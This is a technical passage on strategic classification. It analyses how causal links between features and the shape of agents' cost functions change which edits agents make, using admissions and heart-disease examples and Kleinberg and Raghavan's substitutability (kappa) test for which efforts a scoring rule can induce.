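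Taking *M* from the correlations in existing data can misstate the cost of editing. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) treats a Mahalanobis cost based on the data's covariance as the canonical setting, with ordinary distance as the baseline for independent features. For a linear causal graph whose background terms are uncorrelated, the inverse of the covariance matrix is (*I* − *A*)*D*(*I* − *A*)ᵀ, where *D* contains one over the variance of each background term. This is the right cost matrix only if features that vary more for outside reasons are correspondingly easier to edit, which is often not the case. Credit histories vary greatly in length, for example, but nobody can quickly acquire a longer one. Correlations can also come from a common cause outside the graph. If wealthier families have children with higher test scores and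 more hobbies, the covariance will make the two look like complements, even if neither helps the other.

Direct estimates would be better but are hard to obtain. Kaur and colleagues describe the block-structured cost matrix in their Medicare case study as a proxy rather than an estimate.

### Costs that are not quadratic

For any cost function on edits, the cost of a net change Δ*x* is the cost of the edits (*C*ᵀ)⁻¹Δ*x* that produce it. But only quadratic costs, or functions of them such as the Mahalanobis norm, can be represented by a matrix. Efthymiou and colleagues use weighted *p*-norm costs in their work on desirable effort. With *p* = 2, these become a Mahalanobis cost on net changes. With *p* = 1, each edit has a constant cost per unit, and no matrix can represent the resulting cost on net changes.

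Suppose that practice and memorising each cost 1 per unit, and so does undoing either. An applicant who practises by one unit and raises their score by *b* points, where *b* is at least 1, incurs a cost of 1 for the practice and *b* − 1 for memorising, a total of *b*. Raising only the score, by *b*, would also cost *b*. Practising by one unit without changing the score would cost 2, since the applicant would have to cancel the spillover. Making both changes together therefore costs 2 less than making them separately, however large *b* is. With the quadratic cost, the saving is *b*, so it grows with the size of the change. A single off-diagonal number that is about right for small edits could be badly wrong for large ones.

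### An experiment with off-diagonal costs

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) tested off-diagonal costs in a simulation of university admissions. Its cost function belongs to a family, proposed in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023), that covers any increasing function of a Mahalanobis-type norm.

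In an experiment by Alhanouti and colleagues, a university scores applicants on their result in the SAT, a standardised test, and on their number of extracurricular activities. Applicants can change both features, but this never makes them better qualified. The experiment has two stages with different applicants, and the weights the university chooses in the first stage affect the cost of manipulation in the second. An "anticipating" classifier takes this effect into account, unlike the baseline classifier. Alhanouti and colleagues drew 25 samples of 100 applicants from a dataset of 10,000, which they based on published admissions statistics.

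In the main experiment, the first-stage cost matrix is diagonal, with entries of 3 for the SAT and 6 for activities. Two further runs, labelled positive and negative correlation, add off-diagonal entries. The average numbers of misclassified applicants per 100 were:

| Stage and classifier | Diagonal | "Positive" | "Negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, anticipating | 26.80 | 28.04 | 26.36 |
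| First stage, baseline | 25.92 | 25.40 | 24.44 |
| Second stage, anticipating | 7.43 | 16.05 | 14.08 |
| Second stage, baseline | 23.74 | 35.15 | 42.67 |
| Both stages, anticipating | 34.23 | 44.09 | 40.44 |
| Both stages, baseline | 49.66 | 60.55 | 67.11 |

The anticipating classifier made fewer total errors in every run. Both classifiers did worse with off-diagonal costs than with diagonal ones. Alhanouti and colleagues attribute this to the interaction, which lowers the cost of manipulation in some directions.

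The design makes this explanation doubtful. Both off-diagonal runs use the same first-stage matrix, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 6), so their labels do not refer to the sign of the interaction. The positive off-diagonal entry increases the cost of raising both features together. The runs differ in how the first-stage weights limit the possible costs in the second stage.

The first stage gives a fair comparison with the diagonal case, and the losses there differ by at most 1.5 applicants per 100, with standard errors of 0.75 to 1.01 on each loss. The cost formula would predict a small difference. If the university used weights of 0.85 on the SAT and 0.15 on activities, which are the weights that define who is qualified in the simulation, an applicant could profitably raise their score by up to 0.989 with the diagonal matrix and 0.988 with the off-diagonal one.

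The large differences appear only in the second stage, where the formula for the cost matrix also changes. In the diagonal case, uncertain scaling factors multiply the original entries of 3 and 6. In the off-diagonal case, as the paper writes the formula, the scaling factors replace the matrix's eigenvalues instead of multiplying them. If both factors are 1, the diagonal case keeps its entries of 3 and 6, but the off-diagonal case becomes the identity matrix, which has no interaction and makes manipulation much less costly. With the same weights as before, applicants could then raise their scores by up to 1.73 instead of 0.99. If the code follows the formula, this could explain much of the extra loss even if the interaction plays no role. The experiments also include no first-stage matrix with a negative off-diagonal entry, so they do not show how the method would perform when raising one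 feature lowers the cost of raising the other.

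## Predicting which features an agent will edit

An agent that knows the scoring rule, the causal links and its own costs can work out the lowest-cost way to pass. The principal has to solve the same problem to predict the agent's edits.

Suppose the agent is α points short of the pass mark. An edit *e* changes the features by *C*ᵀ*e*, so the score rises by *h*ᵀ*C*ᵀ*e*, which equals (*Ch*)ᵀ*e*. The vector *z* = *Ch* is called the total contribution. Each entry is the number of points the agent gains per unit edit to that feature, including points from spillovers. The agent's problem is to

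minimise Cost(*e*) subject to *z*ᵀ*e* ≥ α.

The causal links affect this problem only through *z*. In the independent-feature model, *C* is the identity, so *z* = *h* and a unit edit to a feature earns exactly that feature's weight. If a rule gives the patient from the earlier example one point for each point that cholesterol falls, then *h* = (0, 0, 1) but *z* = (0.4, 0.4, 1), so diet and fat loss earn points even though the rule gives them no weight.

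An agent has no reason to edit a feature whose entry in *z* is zero, and gains by lowering one whose entry is negative. Under the cost functions that Efthymiou and colleagues use, lowering a feature costs as much as raising it, and effort never has the opposite sign to *z*. One can therefore measure features with negative entries in the other direction and treat all entries as nonnegative. If decreases were free, as they are under the cost function of Shrivastava and colleagues, an agent could raise its score without limit by lowering a feature with a negative entry. This does not happen in their model because it has no links and no negative weights.

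### Linear costs

Suppose each unit of editing feature *i* costs *c*ᵢ, and the total cost is the sum over features. Editing feature *i* then raises the score by *z*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ points per unit of cost. Let *r* be the largest of these ratios. No mix of edits can gain more than *r* points per unit of cost, so closing the shortfall costs at least α/*r*. The agent achieves this minimum by editing only the feature with the largest ratio, by α/*z*ᵢ units. If several features tie for the largest ratio, closing the shortfall with any mix of them costs the same.

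Efthymiou and colleagues prove this with linear programming, because an optimal solution lies at a corner of the set of passing edits, and at each corner the agent edits a single feature. Shrivastava and colleagues derive the same result for independent features, with *h* in place of *z*.

Their agents, like those of Hardt and colleagues, edit their features only if passing is worth the cost. If passing is worth *V*, the agent closes a shortfall of up to *V* × *r*. The agents of Efthymiou and colleagues have no such limit, so they always pass when they have full information.

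Shrivastava and colleagues show that a principal can offset these edits by raising the pass mark by *V* × *r*, just as the school in the earlier example could require 140 books instead of 100. Ignoring the links between features would give the wrong increase. Suppose a unit of better diet costs the patient 0.3, and lowering cholesterol by one point with a pill costs 1. The best ratio, *r*, is 1 in the independent-feature model, but 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33, with links. An increase based on the independent-feature model would therefore be a quarter too small, and some patients would pass by dieting.

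One reason an agent can end up editing several features, even when costs are linear, is that each feature can only change so far. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that agents can change any feature as far as they want, but someone who smokes two cigarettes a day can only cut down by two. An agent with limits edits the feature with the best ratio of benefit to cost as far as it will go, then moves on to the next best.

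The second is diminishing returns. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the agent a fixed budget of effort instead of a cost. They note that a suitable budget leads to the same behaviour. In the classroom example, with equal weights on test and homework, an hour of studying and an hour of copying homework answers each earn 5 marks, so a student with one hour could split it in any way. Suppose instead that the test and homework scores are each the square root of the weighted effort behind them. The best plan is then to study for 50 minutes and copy for 10, although every minute uses the same amount of the budget.

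### Costs that spread effort

Efthymiou and colleagues also consider costs of the form

(*c*₁*e*₁ᵖ + *c*₂*e*₂ᵖ + …)^(1/*p*), with *p* greater than 1.

Minimising this is the same as minimising the sum inside the brackets. A little more effort on feature *i* adds to that sum at a rate of *p* *c*ᵢ *e*ᵢ^(*p* − 1), and it earns points at a rate of *z*ᵢ. At the cheapest solution the cost per extra point must be the same for every feature the agent edits, because otherwise the agent could save by moving effort from one to another. It follows that

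*e*ᵢ is proportional to (*z*ᵢ/*c*ᵢ)^(1/(*p* − 1)).

The shortfall then determines the total effort. When *p* is 2 and every *c*ᵢ is 1, effort is proportional to *z*, and the cost is α/‖*z*‖, where ‖*z*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *z*.

With linear costs, the agent usually picks a single feature. With *p* above 1, it puts some effort into every feature with a positive *z*, however high its cost, because the first small step costs almost nothing. Such a small first step is unrealistic for many edits, such as enrolling on a course, where the agent has to pay the whole fee.

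*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* calls the Euclidean norm (*p* = 2 with equal prices) by far the most common choice. Chen and colleagues describe it as assuming that each feature's change contributes independently to the cost. That is true of the squared norm but not of the norm itself, under which changing two features by one unit each costs 1.41 instead of 2, so spreading effort across features lowers the total cost. The squared norm would lead to the same mix of edits but could change whether passing is worth it.

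### Quadratic utility

Some models drop the pass mark and let the agent benefit from every extra point. If *K* is the cost matrix for edits, the agent maximises

*z*ᵀ*e* − ½*e*ᵀ*Ke*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives *z* − *Ke* = 0, so *e* = *K*⁻¹*z*. Efthymiou and colleagues prove this in their paper on equal incentives, as part of a more general result for agents who may not know the whole rule. The score rises by *z*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*z*.

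If an agent only needs to pass, and its cost is √(*e*ᵀ*Ke*), it chooses edits in the same proportions, at a cost of α/√(*z*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*z*). This is Chen and colleagues' formula from the previous section, written in terms of edits instead of net changes.

If two edits are substitutes, the agent may let one feature fall even though raising it would earn points. For example, if *z* = (0.4, 1), each edit has a coefficient of 1, and the interaction is 0.8, then *e* is about (−1.11, 1.89).

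### A heart-disease example

Efthymiou and colleagues apply their model to a doctor who wants to reduce patients' risk of cardiovascular disease. The graph has eight features, each on a scale from 0 (least healthy) to 1 (healthiest). Four are habits that the doctor wants patients to change: alcohol consumption, diet, physical activity and smoking. The other four are conditions that the doctor would rather not have patients treat directly: diabetes, hyperlipidaemia (high levels of fats such as cholesterol in the blood), hypertension (high blood pressure) and obesity. All arrows run from habits to conditions:

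| Effect of ↓ on → | Diabetes | Hyperlipidaemia | Hypertension | Obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Diet | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Activity | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Smoking | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0 |

The rule gives no weight to habits, because doctors can't easily observe them and patients often misreport them. Suppose it scores only hypertension, with a weight of 1. In the independent-feature model, the patient's only option is to treat hypertension directly, for instance with medication, at a cost equal to the shortfall α.

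With the links, *z* is 0.62 for alcohol, 0.84 for diet, 0.82 for activity, 0.86 for smoking, 1 for hypertension and 0 for the other conditions. The habits' part of *z* has a length of 1.58, and the whole vector has a length of 1.87. With equal Euclidean costs, the cost of passing is therefore α/1.87, or about 0.53α. For a shortfall of 1, the patient would make these edits:

| Feature | Edit | Points earned |
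|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Diet | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Activity | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Smoking | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hypertension | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The doctor's rule thus leads patients to work mainly on habits that it does not score. Measured by length, the habits' share of the effort is 1.58/1.87, or about 0.85. Rules that score only one of the other conditions give shares of 0.78 to 0.80.

Efthymiou and colleagues use this ratio of lengths to judge how desirable a patient's effort is, but it is easy to misread as a percentage. The share for treating hypertension is 0.53, so the two shares add up to more than 1, although their squares add up to 1. When the two parts have equal lengths, each share is 0.71 rather than 0.5. In this example, the habits account for 76% of the units of effort and 71% of the points.

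The unscored conditions also improve. Through spillovers, each one-unit improvement in hypertension improves diabetes by 0.54, obesity by 0.51 and hyperlipidaemia by 0.50. The independent-feature model would predict no change in them.

### How the cost function changes the prediction

With equal linear costs, the patient treats hypertension directly and changes no habits, because a unit of treatment adds 1 point, while a unit of change in smoking, the most effective habit to change, adds only 0.86. The cost is α, as in the independent-feature model, so the causal links make no difference in this case.

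The mix of edits in the table above adds up to 1.18 units for a shortfall of 1, more than the single unit needed for direct treatment. It is cheaper only because the Euclidean norm gives a discount for spreading effort. Intermediate values of *p* give intermediate results:

| Exponent *p* | Habits' share of effort, by length | Cost of closing a shortfall of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
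| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Treating hypertension alone would cost 1 for every value of *p*, so the last column shows how much the patient saves by also changing habits. Most of the change in behaviour happens between *p* = 1 and *p* = 1.5, so a modeller who is unsure of the cost function's shape should be unsure whether patients will change their habits.

The response also depends on relative costs. With linear costs, the patient switches entirely from treating hypertension to cutting down on smoking if a unit of treatment costs more than 1.16 times as much as a unit of cutting down. With Euclidean-type costs, the response changes gradually. If a unit of any habit, changed on its own, costs twice as much as a unit of treatment, the habits' share falls from 0.85 to 0.37. Taking a tablet is often much easier than changing one's diet, so assuming equal costs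 probably overstates how much patients will change their habits.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) lets costs differ between social groups, because wealthier students, for example, can more easily afford test preparation. If every edit costs one group twice as much, its members make the same mix of edits as everyone else, but the largest shortfall they will close is half as large. If only some costs differ, the groups may edit different features under the same rule. With linear costs, a patient whose treatment costs 1.2 per unit would cut down on smoking, while one whose treatment costs 1 would take the medication.

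The formulas also leave out each patient's starting point. A patient who neither smokes nor drinks is already at the top of both scales and can improve only diet, activity and treatment. With equal Euclidean costs, the habits' share is then 0.76 and the cost is 0.65α, provided that the patient has enough room to improve on each of the three.

### What the heart-disease weights measure

In these results, each weight in the graph is used as the size of an effect, but the weights come from a survey that asked experts whether the effects exist. According to Efthymiou and colleagues, Hasani and colleagues (2024) asked experts to rate from 1 to 7 how likely each link was to be causal, and converted the answers into scores between 0 and 1. Efthymiou and colleagues kept the links that scored above 0.5 and rescaled their scores so that 0.5 became 0 and 1 stayed 1.

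A weight of 0.86 from smoking to hypertension therefore means that the link had an agreement score of 0.93. It doesn't mean that stopping smoking removes 86% of anyone's hypertension, because the score measures how much experts agree that the link exists, not how large the effect is.

The weights also can't be effect sizes on the model's scales. The four weights into hypertension add up to 3.14, so a patient who went from the worst to the best value on every habit would improve by 3.14 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1. The totals for the other three conditions are above 2.

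If all the weights were a quarter as large, a complete change of habits would improve hypertension by about 0.79, which fits on the scale. With equal Euclidean costs, the habits' share of effort would then be 0.37 instead of 0.85, and the cost of passing would be 0.93α instead of 0.53α. The example shows that a rule can encourage effort on features it does not score, but it does not reliably estimate how much effort real patients would put into their habits.

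The graph also has no arrows between conditions, although obesity raises the risk of both diabetes and high blood pressure. If it had an arrow from obesity to hypertension, effort spent directly on losing weight would earn points under the hypertension rule, so the model would predict that agents also put some effort into weight loss.

### Links that make passing more expensive

If all the weights in the rule and in the graph are nonnegative, links never make it harder for an agent to pass. Every entry of *z* is then at least as large as the corresponding entry of *h*, so any edits that let an agent pass without links also let it pass with them. A negative link can make passing harder.

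The heart-disease graph has no negative links. It gives the link from smoking to obesity a weight of 0, though a negative link would be plausible because people who stop smoking often gain weight. Suppose a doctor's rule counts not smoking and having a healthy body weight equally, so *h* = (1, 1), and each unit of improvement in smoking worsens the body-weight feature by 0.6 (an invented number). Then *z* = (1 − 0.6, 1) = (0.4, 1).

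With equal Euclidean costs, the independent-feature model predicts that a patient with a shortfall of 1 improves each feature by 0.5, at a cost of 0.71. When smoking less causes weight gain, the patient reduces smoking by only 0.34 and puts 0.86 into losing weight, of which 0.21 offsets that gain. The cost rises to 0.93, about 31% more. An auditor who ignored the link would underestimate both how hard it is to pass and how much the rule discourages stopping smoking.

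The cost of passing peaks when the link is −1, where smoking less has no net effect on the score, and falls as the link becomes more negative. If the link were −1.5, *z* would be (−0.5, 1), and the lowest-cost way to pass would include smoking more, at a cost of 0.89.

With linear costs, a negative link matters only if it affects the feature with the best ratio. If smoking and weight cost the same to change, the patient can lose weight at a cost of 1, with or without the link. But suppose that smoking less costs only 0.5 per unit. Without the link, the patient would smoke less, at a cost of 0.5. With the link, the ratio for smoking less falls from 2 to 0.8, so the patient loses weight instead, at a cost of 1.

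A positive link can have the same effect if it leads to a feature with a negative weight. In the loan example from an earlier section, the lender scores income minus spending, and half of any extra income goes on spending. This gives *h* = (1, −1) and *z* = (0.5, −1). An applicant who is 0.5 short and has equal linear costs would cut spending by 0.5 and not change income. With equal Euclidean costs, the applicant would earn 0.2 more and cut spending directly by 0.4, at a cost of 0.45. The independent-feature model predicts a change of 0.25 in each, at a cost of 0.35.

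### Whether people choose the cheapest edits

All of these predictions assume the agent solves its problem correctly. In the user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), people divided a budget of effort among features. Their allocations were far from optimal when the features had unequal weights, and were worse when there were more features. Some participants tended to put their whole budget into the feature with the largest weight. The study calculated each score by adding people's improvements to their starting features, so there were no spillovers. With causal links, people would also have to work out *z*, which seems likely to cause more mistakes.

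*How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) compared the theoretical best response with answers from large language models, which people might ask for advice. In a hiring example, the theoretical best response is to put most of the effort into computer skills, but the language models divided it more evenly between computer skills and education. In a public assistance example, the best response is almost entirely to lower one's income, but the models spread effort across all three features. The models' average answers were close to the best response in a law-school example with two features and far from it in a loan example with five. Newer language models may do better.

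Spreading effort across features is the best response to some cost functions, so it is not always a mistake. A principal should check whether a different cost function would explain people's behaviour before concluding that they respond badly to a rule.

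## Testing which behaviour a scoring rule can bring about

A principal who can predict how agents will respond to one rule still does not know whether another rule would do better. A teacher whose students cheat under one grading scheme could try different weights or a more complex scheme, but no scheme can induce some kinds of effort. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a test that identifies these cases without searching through all possible rules.

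### The cheapest substitute

Their version of the classroom example uses more symmetrical numbers than the earlier table. An hour of effort spent studying raises both the test mark and the homework mark by 2. An hour of cheating raises the test mark by 3, and an hour of copying raises the homework mark by 3. The student has a fixed number of hours and wants the highest possible grade, while the teacher wants the student to spend all of those hours studying.

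Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test mark, and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework mark, each adding 3 points an hour. But an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks at once, so replacing it would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 20 minutes longer in total. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each and would save 12 minutes.

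The substitutability of an action, written κ (kappa), is the least total effort, on any mix of actions, that does at least as much for every observed feature as one unit of that action. Let *g*ₖᵢ be the amount by which a unit of action *k* raises feature *i*. Then κ for action *j* is the solution to a linear program:

minimise *y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₘ

subject to *g*₁ᵢ*y*₁ + *g*₂ᵢ*y*₂ + … + *g*ₘᵢ*y*ₘ ≥ *g*ⱼᵢ for every observed feature *i*, with no *y* below zero.

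Every action can substitute for itself, so κ is never more than 1. For studying, κ is 1 when cheating and copying each yield 3, and 0.8 when they each yield 5.

If κ is below 1, no monotone rule can lead the agent to put any effort into the action. A rule is monotone if raising an observed feature never lowers the score. Kleinberg and Raghavan also require that there is always some feature whose increase would raise the score. If a plan includes some of the action, the agent can replace that part with the substitute that takes the least effort. No feature falls, so the score doesn't fall, and some effort is left over. The agent can use that effort to raise the score, so the original plan was not the best one.

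This argument holds for any monotone rule, however it combines the features, including rules with thresholds or bonuses for balance. It also holds when effort has diminishing returns, because a swap that preserves the weighted effort behind each feature preserves the feature itself.

### From kappa to a set of weights

If κ is 1, a simple linear rule is enough. The proof uses duality, a standard result that pairs every linear program with a second one that has the same optimal value. Here the second program chooses the weights *h*:

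maximise *h*₁*g*ⱼ₁ + *h*₂*g*ⱼ₂ + …

subject to *h*₁*g*ₖ₁ + *h*₂*g*ₖ₂ + … ≤ 1 for every action *k*, with no weight below zero.

The principal looks for weights under which action *j* earns as many points per unit of effort as possible, while no action earns more than 1. Action *j* can't earn more than κ. The substitute mix earns at least as much as *j*, because it does at least as much for every feature, and it earns at most 1 point per unit of effort. By duality, some set of weights lets *j* earn exactly κ. If κ is 1, no action earns more than *j* under those weights, so it is optimal for the agent to spend all of its effort on *j*.

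κ is therefore also the largest fraction of the best action's return that any linear rule can give to action *j*. When cheating and copying yield 5, the teacher does best by weighting the two marks equally. Studying then earns 2 points an hour and cheating earns 2.5, so κ is 0.8.

Let *t* be the test's share of the weight, and suppose cheating and copying each yield 3 per hour. An hour of studying earns 2 points, an hour of cheating earns 3*t*, and an hour of copying earns 3(1 − *t*). Studying earns the most when *t* is between 1/3 and 2/3. It ties with copying at 1/3 and with cheating at 2/3. With the invented yields from the earlier section, the range is 1/2 to 2/3, which is why equal weights left the student indifferent between studying and copying.

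Diminishing returns can shift this range but can't remove it. Suppose the student has two hours and the test mark is the square root of the weighted effort behind it, while the homework mark still rises in proportion to effort. After two hours of studying, further effort raises the test mark only a quarter as fast as it would if the mark were proportional to effort. The test must then make up between 2/3 and 8/9 of the total weight.

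Kleinberg and Raghavan combine these results in a theorem. For any plan that uses the agent's whole budget, the following are equivalent:

- Some linear rule makes the plan a best response.
- Some monotone rule makes it a best response.
- For every plan that uses only the same actions, or some of them, there is a linear rule that makes it a best response.

So if simple weights can't bring about a behaviour, a complicated monotone formula can't either. A computer can run the test and find the weights quickly, even for large problems.

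A best response can, however, be tied with another. If a doctor sees only cholesterol, and a unit of dieting lowers it as much as a unit of medication, both have a κ of 1, and no rule can make the patient prefer one to the other. A principal who wants a clear preference should look for weights that leave a margin, as the teacher can by choosing a test share near 1/2.

### Combinations of actions

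The principal may want several kinds of effort at once, but it may not be able to encourage together actions that it can encourage separately. For a set of actions *S*, κ is the least effort that can replace one unit of effort divided among the actions in *S*, across all ways of dividing that unit. A monotone rule can lead the agent to use all the actions in *S* together only if κ is 1, and in that case a linear rule can do it.

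In the classroom with yields of 2 and 3, a teacher could bring about cheating by counting only the test, or copying by counting only the homework. But no monotone rule leads a student to do both. Half an hour of each raises both marks by 1.5, and 45 minutes of studying does the same, so κ for the pair is 0.75. (Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same pattern in a proof, where they put the substitute at 2/3. That would be too little studying, but the proof needs only a number below 1.)

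A student can both study and cheat when the test's share of the grade is 2/3. Every split between the two then earns the same grade, so the teacher can't control which split the student chooses. The theorem's claim that the principal can bring about any proportions is therefore weak when returns are constant. The claim is stronger when returns diminish, because different weights can then lead to different splits.

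A principal has an easier task if it only wants to keep agents within a set of acceptable actions. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that it can do this exactly when at least one action in the set has a κ of 1 on its own. The principal can therefore test the actions one at a time, although choosing the best acceptable mix can be much harder.

### Prices and pass marks

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure everything in units of effort. If actions have different costs, κ becomes the cost of the least costly substitute divided by the cost of the action itself. If κ is 0.8 for studying, the cost of studying would have to fall by 20% for a suitable grading scheme to work, because no substitute would then cost less. A school might achieve this with better textbooks, for instance.

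They leave open the case where the outcome is only pass or fail. A student with a fixed budget who can pass with hours to spare has no reason to use the spare hours well, so the argument about leftover effort fails. The argument still works for an agent that minimises the cost of passing, if costs and effects are linear. Replacing an action with a cheaper substitute leaves every feature at least as high, so the agent still passes a monotone classifier at a lower cost. If κ is 1, the weights from the second program make the action a cheapest way to pass, whatever the shortfall. The test therefore applies to the agents of Efthymiou and colleagues when their costs are linear.

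### What one causal link changes

The test can be applied to a causal graph by treating a direct edit to each feature as an action. The effects *g* are then the entries of the contribution matrix *C* in the columns of the observed features. In the independent-feature model, *C* is the identity, so no edit can replace another. Every observed feature has a κ of 1, and the principal can lead agents to edit any of them by scoring that feature alone. Shrivastava and colleagues' agents, who edit only the feature with the best ratio of weight to cost, would respond this way.

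The smallest graph with a spillover has two features and one arrow, from feature 1 to feature 2, with a positive weight *w*. The total contributions are then

*z*₁ = *h*₁ + *wh*₂ and *z*₂ = *h*₂.

With equal Euclidean costs, the agent divides its effort between the two features in proportion to *z*, so the principal can bring about only the mixes of effort that match a *z* it can produce. Without the link, *z* equals *h*, and the principal can get any mix by using that mix as its weights.

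Suppose feature 1 is the amount of credit a borrower opens on new cards, and feature 2 is the improvement in their credit utilisation. Borrowers can also edit utilisation directly by paying off debt. A lender that scores both features and wants efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂ needs the weights *h*₁ = *e*₁ − *we*₂ and *h*₂ = *e*₂. These weights always exist, so the lender can get any nonnegative mix of efforts despite the link between the features. The same is true of every graph without loops, because *C* is then invertible, as Efthymiou and colleagues prove in their paper on equal incentives.

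The weights may have to be negative, though. If the lender wants borrowers only to pay off debt, it has to set *h*₁ = −*wh*₂, which deducts exactly as many points for a new card as the card adds by lowering utilisation.

Many principals could not use such a rule, for example because people would object to losing points when a feature improves. If weights cannot be negative, *z*₁ is at least *wz*₂, so effort on feature 1 is at least *w* times effort on feature 2. With *w* = 0.5, borrowers put at least half as much effort into opening cards as into paying off debt, whatever nonnegative weights the lender chooses.

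The limit is tighter when a feature is hidden. Suppose now that feature 1 is a patient's diet, which the doctor can't see, and feature 2 is their cholesterol, with *w* = 0.4. The doctor has to set *h*₁ to zero, so *z* is (0.4*h*₂, *h*₂). The patient therefore puts 0.4 units of effort into diet for each unit of direct treatment, and a larger weight on cholesterol doesn't change this ratio. Without the link between diet and cholesterol, the patient would put no effort into diet.

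| What the principal can do | Reachable efforts without the link | Reachable efforts with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Score both features, with any weights | Any mix | Any mix |
| Score both, with no negative weights | Any mix | *e*₁ at least *we*₂ |
| Score only feature 2 | Feature 2 only | *e*₁ exactly *we*₂ |

With equal linear costs, the agent edits only one feature. If *w* is above 1, editing feature 1 by 1/*w* raises feature 2 by a full unit, so κ for feature 2 is 1/*w* and no monotone rule leads the agent to edit feature 2 directly. If *w* is below 1, the principal can bring about edits to feature 2 by scoring it alone, but can bring about edits to feature 1 only if it observes that feature. If feature 1 is hidden, the agent won't edit it, because editing feature 2 directly by *w* units achieves the same gain in feature 2 as one unit of effort on feature 1, at lower cost.

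For larger graphs with equal Euclidean costs, the required weights are *h* = (*I* − *A*)*e*, where *A* is the matrix of direct effects and *e* lists the effort the principal wants on each feature. The weight on a feature is the effort wanted on it, minus the effort wanted on each feature it directly affects, multiplied by that effect's coefficient. For the patient with three features, the principal can get equal effort on diet, fat loss and cholesterol with weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and effort on the cholesterol pill alone with weights of −0.2, −0.4 and 1.

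The two limits therefore affect different principals. A ban on negative weights causes trouble when a feature that the principal doesn't want agents to edit lies upstream of one that it does. A doctor who prefers diet to pills has the opposite order, and could simply score diet if it weren't hidden. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) represents hidden features with a matrix that keeps the visible features and sets the hidden ones to zero. A principal that scores four features out of eight chooses only four weights, so it can't set eight efforts independently.

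The problem is worse when a hidden feature has a negative link to the scored one. In the earlier example, each unit of improvement in smoking worsened body weight by 0.6. If the doctor scores only body weight, *z* is (−0.6, 1), and the model predicts that patients smoke more to lose weight. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test does not cover this case because it assumes that no action lowers a feature.

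### Which habits can the doctor encourage?

In the heart-disease graph from the previous section, suppose the doctor scores only the four medical conditions and none of the four habits. With equal linear costs, the test gives these results:

| Edit of one unit | Points if each condition has a weight of 1 | Cheapest substitute | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 3.38 | None cheaper | 1 |
| Activity | 3.28 | 0.976 diet | 0.976 |
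| Smoking | 1.72 | 0.619 diet and 0.340 hypertension treatment | 0.959 |
| Alcohol | 1.50 | 0.738 diet and 0.005 obesity treatment | 0.743 |
| Treating one condition | 1.00 | None cheaper | 1 |

With equal weights, improving diet is the best edit, so a patient who is α points short improves their diet by α/3.38 and changes nothing else. Diet stays the best edit unless a single condition carries more than about 84% of the weight. This is because each unit of diet improvement adds at least 0.84 times the total weight to the score, however the doctor divides it, while each unit of treatment adds only the weight on the condition treated. The rule in the previous section put all the weight on hypertension, so patients with linear costs chose treatment.

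No monotone rule on these four features leads patients to exercise more, drink less or smoke less. Activity improves each condition by 0.82 and diet improves each by at least 0.84, so 0.82/0.84 = 0.976 units of diet can replace a unit of activity. Replacing a unit of smoking reduction takes two edits. Improving diet by 0.619 units matches the 0.52 effect of smoking less on diabetes and exceeds its effects on hyperlipidaemia and obesity. It also improves hypertension by 0.52, so the patient needs another 0.34 of direct treatment to match the 0.86 from smoking less. For alcohol, 0.738 units of diet match the effect of drinking less on hypertension but fall 0.005 short of its effect on obesity.

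The doctor also cannot lead a patient to treat two conditions directly, because improving diet achieves the same result with less effort. Half a unit each of diabetes and hypertension treatment, one unit in total, improves each condition by 0.5, as do 0.595 units of diet. A monotone rule can bring about only a better diet, treatment of one condition, or both. In the independent-feature model, the doctor could encourage treatment of any condition or combination of conditions, but could not encourage any habits.

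These results depend heavily on the weights in the graph, which are not effect sizes. Activity fails the test by 2.4%, too small a margin to support a medical conclusion. The result for diet is also fragile. If every weight were a quarter as large, as in the previous section's rescaled graph, treating the four conditions directly by 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.215 units, a total of 0.845, would match a unit of diet. κ for diet would then fall below 1, and no monotone rule on these features would encourage any habit. Diet passes the test only if the true effects are at least about 30% of the weights in the graph.

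The shape of the cost function matters as much. With equal Euclidean costs and equal weights on the conditions, patients put some effort into all four habits, and the habits' share of the effort, measured by length, is 0.93. But the doctor still has little control over the mix. Effort on activity is between 0.95 and 0.98 times effort on diet, whatever nonnegative weights the doctor gives the four conditions.

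A doctor who wants patients to exercise could instead subsidise exercise. With linear costs and a suitable scoring rule, a subsidy that cut the cost of exercise by slightly more than 2.4% would be enough. Observing exercise directly would also work. If each condition has a weight of 1, any weight above 0.10 on activity makes activity the best edit.

If a doctor asks patients how much they exercise instead of observing it, they can also misreport, which raises only the reported figure. The lowest-effort substitute for a unit of exercise is then 0.976 units of diet and one unit of false reporting. The doctor can still encourage exercise if false reporting takes at least 1/42 as much effort as exercising. For alcohol, it would have to take at least about a quarter as much effort as drinking less. Lying on a form probably takes less effort than either threshold, so a doctor would need a record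 that is harder to fake.

### Different kinds of agent

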